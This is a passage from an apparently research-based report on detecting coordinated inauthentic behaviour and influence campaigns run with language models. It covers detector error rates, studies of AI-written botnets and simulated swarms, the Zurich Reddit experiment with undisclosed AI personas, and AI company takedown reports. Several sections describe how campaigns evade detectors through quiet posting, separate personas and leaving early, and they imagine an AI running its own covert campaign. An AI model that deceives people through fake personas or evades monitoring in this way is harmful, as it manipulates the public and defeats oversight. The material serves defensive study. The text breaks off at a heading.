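A high similarity score may mean only that people are working together, as trade unions and protest movements do. Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in 2018 to separate deception from ordinary cooperation. A later definition from its parent company, Meta, requires fake accounts to be "central to the operation" (quoted in Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026, *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*). Di Marco and colleagues describe the accounts in their own British election data only as coordinated, because public data can't establish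 whether an account is authentic.

*Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) treats coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. Activists may coordinate openly under their own names, and a person with one fake account may deceive people without coordinating with anyone. According to the paper, researchers have been much better at finding coordination than at telling whether it is authentic. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 125 papers and found that researchers do not agree on what counts as coordination.

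Pacheco and colleagues compared the hashtags that accounts used on one day in 2018, and the largest group they found was 404 accounts calling for stricter gun laws. The accounts had posted through an app that tweeted at President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million tweets from late 2023 and found 541 accounts in 11 coordinated groups. They checked 191 of the groups' most widely shared posts and judged 12 to be misleading, all from three groups. The other groups mostly posted advocacy, messages of religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

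A comparison with ordinary users can remove some of these errors. An earlier study concluded that thirteen states were coordinating their influence operations with each other. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis with a control group of people who had discussed the same subjects at the same time. The control accounts showed similar connections across countries, and the evidence that the states were working together disappeared.

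The distinction is even harder to draw when a campaign succeeds. By the ninth month of the campaign against the inspection bill, real people are repeating the invented residents' arguments and sharing the petition. They would probably appear in the same cluster as the fake accounts, so a platform that removed the whole cluster would silence them too.

### When the targets are rare

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a hidden campaign. A detector finds 90 per cent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It therefore flags 900 campaign accounts and about 100,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. At ten minutes each, checking every flagged account would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work.

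Published precision figures don't reveal this problem, because researchers test their methods on collections in which campaign accounts are fairly common. In Luceri and colleagues' data, about 1 account in 17 belonged to a campaign. If they tested on the full dataset, a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 imply a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 per cent. On the imaginary platform, the same software would find 700 campaign accounts and flag more than 200,000 innocent ones, so its precision would fall from 95 per cent to about 0.3 per cent.

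False alarms may also affect some people more than others. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested detectors on Telegram channels covering the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. The false alarms from one detector, which compared the meaning of posts, fell unevenly on channels with different political perspectives. A platform that acted on such flags without checking them could end up favouring one side of a dispute.

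### Platform records and tips

Platforms can narrow the search with records that outsiders never see. When someone opens an account, logs in or buys an advertisement, the platform can record the network address, the device, the phone number and the payment card. Once staff have found that one of the forty residents is fake, they can search these records for the others.

These records can reduce false alarms if they provide an independent test. Suppose a check of login records catches 90 per cent of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent ones. The check would cut the first detector's flags from 900 campaign accounts and 100,000 innocent ones to 810 and 1,000. The share of correct flags would rise from less than 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

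In practice the check would be less clear-cut. Students in one hall of residence may share a network address, and a careful operator can give each persona its own phone and connection, though every account adds to the cost. Platforms publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell how often such checks succeed.

Twitter used to publish one such record, the name of the app that sent each tweet. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) examined these names in 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. They found that a dozen apparently unrelated campaigns had posted through a family of 48 apps with almost identical names, probably because the campaigns rented the same service. Other apps imitated the names of well-known ones, in one case by replacing an "o" with a Greek letter that looks the same.

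Pote and colleagues had ordinary users to compare for 26 campaigns. On these, five public behaviours gave a median AUC of only 0.56, and adding the app names raised it to 0.64. This is still weak, but the increase came from a single kind of record, and the platform holds many more.

Investigations often start when users report suspicious accounts, journalists follow up odd stories, or other companies pass on what they find. In 2018, for example, a tip from the security company FireEye led Facebook to a network linked to Iran. Pote and colleagues followed up complaints from people who had tried a set of online games and said the games' apps were using their Twitter accounts. They connected a test account to one of the apps, which promptly used it to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts, without any notification.

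The same detector is far more useful when a tip narrows the search. Suppose one of the two hundred real people whom the invented residents befriended grows suspicious and complains. The platform then runs its detector on the 2,000 members of the local groups instead of all 100 million accounts. At the original error rates, it would flag about 36 of the forty invented residents and only two real people.

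A longer campaign gives users more time to report an account, but they would have to doubt someone they have come to think of as a friend, and the platform would need staff who take the complaint seriously.

### Shrinking access

Outside researchers learned much of what they know from data that platforms chose to release. Twitter published more than 141 datasets on influence operations from 21 countries. Pote and colleagues report that the company, now called X, no longer makes these archives available, has removed the app names, and has made access to its data extremely expensive for researchers. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to track how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement is open mainly to academics and non-profit researchers with approved applications.

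Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request non-public data from the largest platforms under the European Union's Digital Services Act. This may eventually restore some of the access they lost, but in October 2026 Silva and colleagues still described data on past and current operations as extremely difficult to obtain.

As a result, researchers still test new methods on old campaigns. Silva, Pote, Panayiotou and their colleagues all used the same collection of labelled operations, which Twitter had taken down by 2021. Their accuracy figures therefore come from campaigns that ended before the release of ChatGPT, and are little evidence of how well the methods would detect accounts run by language models.

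Investigation teams have shrunk as well. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed most of its staff, including many who worked on countering manipulation. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group whose reports helped Pote and colleagues interpret several of the networks they found, lost most of its staff in 2024. In February 2025 the US government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. Platforms seldom publish how many investigators they employ, so outsiders can't measure how much capacity was left in 2026. With fewer investigators, a campaign that leaves as many traces as before can take longer to find.

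## Testing detectors on accounts run by language models

Operators of older networks often posted the same text and links from many accounts because writing separate posts took time. A language model can quickly write a different message for each account, so copied text may no longer reveal a campaign. Since 2023, researchers have been testing which other signs can still identify these accounts.

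### Predictions about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) defines an AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying their wording, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Its 22 authors include Filippo Menczer, who helped develop the standard procedure for finding coordinated accounts, and Nick Bostrom.

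Schroeder and colleagues argue that swarms of AI agents can evade older detectors of coordination by using local slang and posting at irregular times. But they also expect swarms to leave statistical signs of coordination, or "imperfect fingerprints", and want platforms to scan for these continuously. They think operators would then adapt, perhaps by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They expect no defence to stop every campaign, so they want detection to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered.

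The escape and the fingerprints are both projections, and the article reports no test of a detector on a swarm. Its narrower evidence about the present is that language models have changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies and that deepfakes appeared in several election campaigns in 2024. Investigators reported state campaigns run by AI agents in September 2026, but a month later *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still listed as a research priority finding a way to measure how swarm-like a campaign is.

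### Judging accounts one at a time

Researchers found an early network of AI-written Twitter accounts because some of the accounts posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. Those refusals often contained a stock phrase identifying ChatGPT as an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. In a sample of 100, they judged that 76 were probably people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, and a search for those links produced 1,140 accounts, which mostly promoted cryptocurrencies. They named the network fox8 after one of the websites. The operator had registered the first of the three websites less than eleven weeks before the search period ended.

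Once Yang and Menczer knew which accounts to examine, they found plenty of coordination. On average, each account followed about 13 others in the network. Two accounts in the network were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group that had also posted the phrase.

Each account looked human on its own. Botometer, a program that scores accounts on more than a thousand features, flagged almost none of them. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI writing, gave scores near zero even to the refusals. OpenAI's own text detector did better, with an F1 score of 0.84 on a collection in which half the accounts were bots. But when Yang and Menczer tried it on 1,986 randomly chosen accounts, it flagged 815. They checked the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from very short posts such as "amen",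 which scored above the cut-off.

Yang and Menczer did not test whether a search for coordination would have found fox8 without the refusals. They thought many more such botnets probably went unnoticed, since other operators might be less careless. About 81 per cent of the refusals were responses to requests for harmful content. An AI running a campaign for its own purposes would probably not refuse its own requests, so investigators could not count on finding refusals.

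In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a larger collection from records of 1,907 real users from six news forums on Reddit and 1,000 simulated accounts run by the model GPT-4o mini. They instructed the simulated accounts to spread false stories about three major news topics while also discussing other news, and matched the accounts' profiles to the statistics of real users. They then tested 11 detectors of several types on this collection and on older ones. The table gives the best accuracy, in per cent, for each type of detector on the BotSim collection and three of the older ones.

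| Main evidence used | Cresci-15 | Twibot-20 | Twibot-22 | BotSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account statistics | 97.0 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Text of posts | 96.2 | 85.1 | 72.6 | 67.6 |
| Network of interactions | 98.6 | 86.9 | 79.6 | 89.9 |

Detectors that read the posts did little better than a program that labelled every BotSim account as human, which would be right about 66 per cent of the time. Detectors that used who interacted with whom did much better. The loss of accuracy on BotSim also depends on which dataset it is compared with. Twibot-22, which has less reliable labels, was harder than BotSim for two of the three types of detector.

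The good result for interaction networks may be partly due to BotSim's design. Its human accounts were recordings, so the bots could reply to them but got no replies back. A detector might learn to spot accounts that nobody answers, which would not help it find invented residents with two hundred real friends.

Newer detectors can recover some of the lost accuracy. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) presents one designed for accounts run by language models, and it outperformed 11 others on the fox8 and BotSim data. But it was trained on labelled accounts from the same networks, and defenders would not have such examples from a new campaign.

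### Comparing accounts with each other

To test coordination detectors, researchers need campaigns whose members they already know. Antonakaki and Ioannidis added fictional campaigns to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels in the summer of 2025. Each campaign had five, ten or twenty channels, and a language model wrote all their posts. Every campaign channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, in the style of a real channel. Most also published four posts a day that pushed an invented story, such as a claim that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid.

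Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried five kinds of detector on 20 versions of the campaign. The scores below are AUC, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Campaigns that showed it clearly | Other campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | 1.00 | About 0.5 |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 | 0.63–0.81 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 |

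These results support Schroeder and colleagues' claim about older detectors. Each of the first three signals detected only campaigns with the habit it measures, and accounts run by a language model can operate without any of those habits.

The last detector converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then uses these lists to compare channels, much as the electrician and the nurse were compared by their links. It found every campaign that published four campaign posts a day, including those in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Its scores fell only for quiet campaigns, which made vaguer claims and posted them a quarter as often.

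Even with an AUC of 0.94, about a dozen of the 195 real channels would rank as more suspicious than a typical campaign channel. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from a quiet campaign. In the harder of the two quiet tests, a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten campaign channels would also have flagged about 32 real ones.

Many of those real channels relay reports from the same news agencies or repeat each other's political views. A longer campaign would give investigators more posts to compare, but it would not make such channels look less alike. Agrawal and colleagues identified this difficulty for sequential tests. Antonakaki and Ioannidis looked at only two weeks of each campaign, so they could not tell how much several months of data would help.

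### Coordination that nobody planned

The campaign channels in the Telegram test expressed similar meanings because the researchers gave them all the same story to tell. AI agents with more freedom might produce fewer similarities. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a simulated social network of 50 agents, all run by the model Llama 3.3. Ten were told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed.

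In the first condition, the ten campaign agents knew the goal but not which other agents shared it. In the second, they also knew their teammates, and in the third, they discussed results every five rounds and adopted a joint strategy. Each condition had three runs of 50 rounds.

Even in the first condition, 82 per cent of the campaign agents' reposts were of posts by other campaign agents. The figure would have been about 18 per cent if they had chosen at random among the other 49 agents. The campaign agents' actual share rose to 96 per cent when they knew their teammates and was 94 per cent when they also planned together. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91 across the three conditions, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents. Their choices of what to repost were also about three times as similar as those of ordinary agents.

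Orlando and colleagues conclude that agents can develop the habits of human-run campaigns without human guidance. The first condition is the best evidence for this, because the instructions in the second explicitly told agents to coordinate, according to an appendix to the paper. But even in the first, all ten agents were instructed to promote the same candidate and a hashtag that nobody else used at the start, which would make their posts similar and help them find each other.

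The simulation is therefore some evidence that a shared goal leaves a pattern even when no central operator assigns the work. It doesn't show that the pattern would survive an attempt to hide it, since nobody asked these agents to be discreet. The researchers measured the similarities but didn't test a detector on them.

### How loud a campaign has to be

Quiet campaigns were the hardest to detect on Telegram, but they might also persuade fewer people. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, studied how a campaign's size and activity affected a simulated crowd. They created 200 human-like agents with opinions and habits taken from Reddit users and let them debate for 50 rounds. They repeated the debates with 80 campaign agents arguing against the crowd's initial majority view.

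The effect varied greatly between topics. With the campaign, 35 per cent of the crowd ended up opposing capitalism, compared with 2 per cent without it. The share opposing abortion rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent, while the share opposing feminism rose by only half a percentage point.

Further runs on abortion suggest that a campaign needs many agents posting often to shift opinion. Five or twenty campaign agents had no detectable effect, and a change began to appear only with forty. Eighty agents clearly shifted opinion when they posted every round, but had little effect when they posted every eighth round. If people behaved similarly, a campaign that posted little enough to escape a detector might often fail to achieve much, which would support the view that an effective campaign would be noticed early.

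One run, however, suggests that a single account with a large audience could sway opinion, leaving detectors no partner accounts to compare it with. He et al. placed one campaign agent in a crowd of 50 and varied how many of the others could see its posts. The share of the crowd that ended up against abortion was 10.4 per cent when nobody could see the posts and 42.9 per cent when everybody could.

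The final share against abortion was one percentage point higher than without a campaign when the 80 agents left after ten rounds, and 5.5 points higher when they left after 30. He and colleagues warn that agents could therefore leave before anyone noticed them, and that detection must work almost in real time. They argue that such a campaign would leave no traceable presence, but they tested no detector. A platform that keeps old posts and login records could still investigate afterwards, though opinions would already have changed by then.

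### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them. The researchers used language models to write comments under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the models also used another model's guesses about the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on that person's past posts. The researchers checked each comment before posting it (Willison, 2025, *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*).

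According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments in about four months and received 137 deltas. No outsider is known to have uncovered the experiment. The researchers themselves disclosed it to the forum's moderators in March 2025, as part of their approved study plan. The moderators complained to the university and told users about the experiment on 26 April (*META*, 2025, preserved by the AI Incident Database).

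Reddit's automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other users without telling the owner, according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, Administrata's repost of an article by the news site 404 Media. Yet Reddit said it had not known about the experiment, as 404 Media reported in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* (2025). Apparently nobody connected the banned accounts as parts of one operation. An AI's campaign could lose many accounts in the same way without giving the public any warning.

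The available accounts of the case do not mention any user who worked out what was happening, though some may have had private suspicions. One of the forum's rules seems to discourage users from calling each other fake, since the moderators had to explain that the rule did not apply to discussion of their announcement.

The first formula for cumulative detection gives outsiders an 83 per cent chance of discovering the experiment if each comment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing it. The lack of discovery across 1,783 comments suggests a chance below about 1 in 600 per comment, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This is weak evidence from a single case, and even a chance that low wouldn't protect a large campaign for long, since the forty invented residents would send as many messages in nine days.

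The experiment was in one respect easier to hide than a political campaign, because its accounts argued against whatever view a user had posted and so had no common message for a detector to find. The human checks may also have removed suspicious comments. But the accounts wrote publicly in a forum where people look for weaknesses in each other's arguments, and they received deltas without anyone concluding that they were part of an experiment.

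### How far the simulations carry over

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to learn how swarms behave, and they want to use simulations to test detectors. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried this with a simulated version of their Telegram network, in which a language model imitated 100 real channels. They added some of the campaigns they had already planted in the real data. The detector that compares meanings had an AUC of at least 0.87 on these campaigns in the real data, but at most 0.61 in the simulation.

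Most of the difference came from the simulated crowd. On the detector's measure of coordination, the simulated ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar to each other as the real ones. They reacted to the same news in the style of the same model, so they already looked like a campaign. The simulated channels also reacted too weakly to events. On the first day of the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, real channels posted 10.6 times as much about the region's conflicts as on a typical day the week before, compared with 2.2 times for the simulated ones.

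The other simulations may have similar faults. Simulated users who are too alike can hide a campaign, as they did here, and may also change their opinions too easily or all at once. He and colleagues checked that their agents could express opinions like those of the Reddit users they imitated, but not whether the campaign's posts would change real people's minds. Results from campaigns planted in real conversations therefore deserve more weight than those from wholly simulated networks.

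Another limitation is that Qiao, Orlando, Antonakaki and their colleagues all ran their campaigns with models released in 2024, which are far behind the best of late 2026. A simple classifier could tell the simulated Telegram posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, so writing style was a strong clue that a post came from that model. Newer models may write more varied text, but nobody has repeated these tests with them.

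In the Telegram simulation, 10 to 15 ordinary channels began to repeat the campaign's story in their own words when they could see its posts. The detector then flagged many of these channels along with the campaign's own. To distinguish the channels the campaign persuaded from those it ran, Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest looking at each account's history, how its place in the network changes and who influenced whom.

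They also warn that real platforms may come to resemble their simulation. As more people write posts with language models, genuine accounts could become more alike, and even the loud campaigns that detectors now find by the meaning of their posts could become harder to pick out.

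## Reading the record of AI-assisted campaigns caught since 2024

Since 2024, companies that make language models have published investigations of people who used their products to run influence campaigns. These investigations are better evidence than simulations, which cannot measure how long a real operator goes unnoticed.

The company behind a chatbot can read an operator's requests for posts, often along with the operator's plans and notes, while a social network such as Facebook receives the finished posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the company, which makes the chatbot Claude, can sometimes stop an operation that is still being set up. Once the operator has published the material, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to follow it.

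OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not brought the operators significantly larger audiences. One operator was Stoic, an Israeli company that used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments and to invent people to post them. According to the business newspaper Calcalist, Meta removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts before the network had won a real audience. The network had fewer than 500 followers on Facebook. In KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, pointed out that operators can produce material with a language model but still need a credible way to put it in front of people.

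### The Breakout Scale

In 2020 Nimmo had devised the Breakout Scale, a six-step scale of how far an influence campaign has spread beyond its own accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. In outline, the categories are:

1. The material stays in one community on one platform.
2. It appears on several platforms without catching on among real users, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It appears on several platforms, and real communities on them begin to pick it up.
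4. It crosses into other media, such as newspapers or radio.
5. Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people respond to it or spread it.
6. It leads to a change of policy, a call for violence or some other concrete action.

The category depends on the furthest point the material reached, so a claim that one politician repeats can score higher than a video that a million people watch on a single platform. Until October 2026, few of OpenAI's cases had scored above 2, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

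### Fake residents, institutes and journalists

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns from China. In one, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", accounts posing as Americans complained on X that data centres were raising electricity bills. The operators took real news stories about electricity auctions and asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips to go with them. OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private technology company whose clients include provincial governments.

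They also had ChatGPT write and edit their work reports. One report explained how to last on Facebook by building personas with believable daily lives, keeping backup accounts, and running the accounts separately so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. This is sensible advice for evading detectors that compare accounts, but by using ChatGPT the operators had shared it with OpenAI, which was looking for operations like theirs.

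The other campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade policy. Some of its accounts interacted with a second set of fake accounts, whose owners claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Accounts from both sets once quoted the same post within a few hours, and OpenAI found that every account quoting it looked fake. All of them were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X had apparently suspended them without OpenAI's help. OpenAI put the campaign in Category One.

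Two months later OpenAI exposed a more elaborate deception. The International Burke Institute presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and claimed that Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky were among them. Its website, registered in February 2025, ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favored Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the investigation began with social media posts that operators in Russia had written with ChatGPT to promote the institute. The investigators then checked 36 articles on the website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. Another called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

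Anyone could have found these clues, and some had been on the website for months. Yet OpenAI knew of no earlier report on the campaign when it published its findings on 25 August 2026, eighteen months after the operators registered the site. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The institute's own posts drew few views, though the Telegram channels linked to it generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

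OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, disclosed two campaigns that had reached much further. OpenAI rated a Russian campaign in Latin America, which it named "Dark Clark", at 5, and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines", at 4.

The Russians ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, under an invented leader called Mia Clark. They hired people in Latin America to do its research, who apparently worked in good faith without knowing who was behind the centre. These employees wrote much of what it published, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also spread forgeries, including a fake recording released during protests in Bolivia in May 2026. In it, a water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water, which the government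 publicly denied.

Much of the reason for the rating of 5 is a chain of events described in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators told their superiors that they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine. These featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The operators also took credit for events they had not caused, so their reports are poor evidence of their influence unless someone else confirms them.

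In Bogus Bylines, operators in Iran invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also wrote batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, thinks an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years earlier to write well enough for real publications, according to NPR.

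### Operators that returned after exposure

A campaign can resume after investigators have published its methods. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how a Russian operation returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. The operators, apparently a marketing company, ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. By January 2025, an AI-generated newsreader linked to the operation was praising Russia on TikTok. The operators now made their videos with other companies' tools and asked ChatGPT for far fewer images. The French agency VIGINUM observed that their use of AI images had fallen sharply since Meta and OpenAI published their reports.

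The second attempt did no better than the first. In August 2025 the operation's main X account had 172 followers. OpenAI also lowered its rating of the original operation's reach from 3 to 2, because the campaign's "partnerships" with British websites had probably never existed. The operators had exploited technical flaws to place material on those sites without the owners' knowledge.

Other operators switched AI providers. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an "influence-as-a-service" business that ran more than 100 personas for its clients. OpenAI's October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, linked that business to the operator behind "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI's June 2025 report of the same title lists STORM-2035, an Iranian operation, as another that came back.

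A campaign's first exposure by investigators may serve as a warning even if the campaign later resumes. But operators also learn what to avoid from each published investigation, and an AI planning a campaign could read all of them before it began.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose them because they were notable, so they are not a representative sample of what people attempt. It put one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It did not rate the ninth, a group of four accounts whose users wrote material for Russian state media.

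The Category Four case was Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operative used Claude to write its daily output, along with staff contracts that required loyalty to the president and to Russia. The operative also tried to get Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but Claude refused. The station had an FM transmitter, so the operation didn't need a network of fake accounts to find an audience. Across its cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material.

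Operations that had to build their own audience did worse. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. It registered the sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and promoted them with more than 300 accounts on X. The sites shared infrastructure, and on 11 September 2025 they published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. Most of the articles attracted little visible interest.

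A Turkish company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, sold a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections. It managed about a thousand fake X accounts, which behaved normally for a while before joining a campaign. One request was for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account.

One person in Bangladesh with 29 Claude accounts wrote a program that requested 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. A second program scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The operator boasted in private that "no one knows the news is fake". An operation working for the United Arab Emirates ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic could not confirm that they delivered it.

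Anthropic found seven of the nine operations through its own systems and investigations, and the other two through outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation, pointed Anthropic to the radio station. OpenAI alerted Anthropic to a Kenyan operator who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban and was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of exactly 50.

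### Campaigns run by AI agents

In most of these cases, people used a language model as a writer or an office assistant. On 18 September 2026 *The New York Times* reported on campaigns that left much more of the work to AI agents. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents from Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, in some cases after disabling the safeguards. People still decided what the campaigns were for, but the agents opened fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, filled in the profiles, and wrote and published posts without step-by-step instructions. They also replied to other users, according to Al Bayan's *US intelligence dismantles an Iranian network of "AI agents" on social media* (2026, in Arabic).

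The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary residents of large American cities and commented on posts by journalists and politicians. They had about 80,000 followers in the first half of 2026. This is probably the network that Meta disclosed on 27 August in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). The Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026) reported that the network had about 79,400 followers on Instagram. It was small, with four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported only that the operators had made some of the content with AI, so it is unclear how much of the network the agents ran on their own.

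US officials told the newspaper that China had tested the same methods. They linked two further campaigns to private companies in Israel. One of the companies, IntelEye, had bought 10,000 accounts and had them run by agents using the Chinese model DeepSeek. About 1,000 of the accounts worked, and they posted for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. IntelEye's co-founder said the company was conducting defensive research and the agents had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

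US intelligence agencies and outside security experts traced the campaigns to these groups. An operator can run a downloaded model on its own machines, where no AI company can read the prompts or cut off access, so the investigators had to rely on other evidence. Security researchers described the campaigns as still fairly crude, so these cases are evidence that investigators can catch agents without the model developer's help, but not that they could catch skilful ones.

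### What the dates show

The table lists the best-documented of these campaigns. The date of exposure is when someone outside the campaign made it public, and the numbers under "Reach" are categories on the Breakout Scale.

| Campaign and operator | Start | Exposed | Time to exposure | Found by | What gave it away | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoic (Israeli company) | Unknown | May 2024 | Unknown | Meta, OpenAI | Fake and stolen accounts | Under 500 Facebook followers |
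| Influence-as-a-service (commercial operator) | Unknown | 2025 | Unknown | Anthropic | Use of Claude | Unknown |
| Stop News, second run (apparently a Russian marketing company) | By January 2025 | October 2025 | About 9 months | OpenAI | Same fake news outlets as before | 2 |
| Data Center Bandwagon (probably a Chinese technology company) | Unknown | June 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI | Prompts and work reports on ChatGPT | Little beyond its own accounts |
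| Tech and Tariffs (Chinese operators) | Late 2025 | June 2026 | 6–8 months | OpenAI; X separately | Prompts on ChatGPT; linked accounts | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (Russian operators) | February 2025 | August 2026 | 18 months | OpenAI | Posts written with ChatGPT | Low 3 |
| Iranian accounts posing as Americans | Unknown | August 2026 | Unknown | Meta | Unknown | About 79,400 followers |
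| Fake news sites (LKM Company, France) | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | About 15 months | Anthropic | Use of Claude; shared hosting; matching articles | 2 |
| Malaysian elections (BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, Turkey) | By May 2026 | September 2026 | About 4 months or more | Anthropic | Use of Claude | 2 |
| Radio Lengo Songo (Russian operative) | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic | Tip from investigators | 4 |
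| Kenyan tweets (unidentified local operator) | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | OpenAI, Anthropic | Return to ChatGPT after a ban | 1 |
| IntelEye (Israeli company) | Unknown | September 2026 | Unknown | US officials and security experts | Unknown | Little, according to the company |
| Dark Clark (Russian operators) | Unknown, but by March 2026 | October 2026 | Over 6 months | OpenAI | Reports to superiors on ChatGPT | 5 |
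| Bogus Bylines (Iranian operators, apparently for hire) | July 2025 | October 2026 | 14–15 months | OpenAI | Use of ChatGPT | 4 |

Half of the campaigns have no usable start date. The others ran for about four to eighteen months before they were exposed, and three of them ran longer than the nine months that the forty invented residents needed.

These times are rough. They are counted from the first visible act, such as registering a website, and planning may have begun well before. Investigators also often identify a campaign some time before they publish, which makes detection look slower than it was. Anthropic stopped LKM Company's operation at some point between December 2025 and August 2026, perhaps as little as six months after it began.

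### Why investigators found these campaigns

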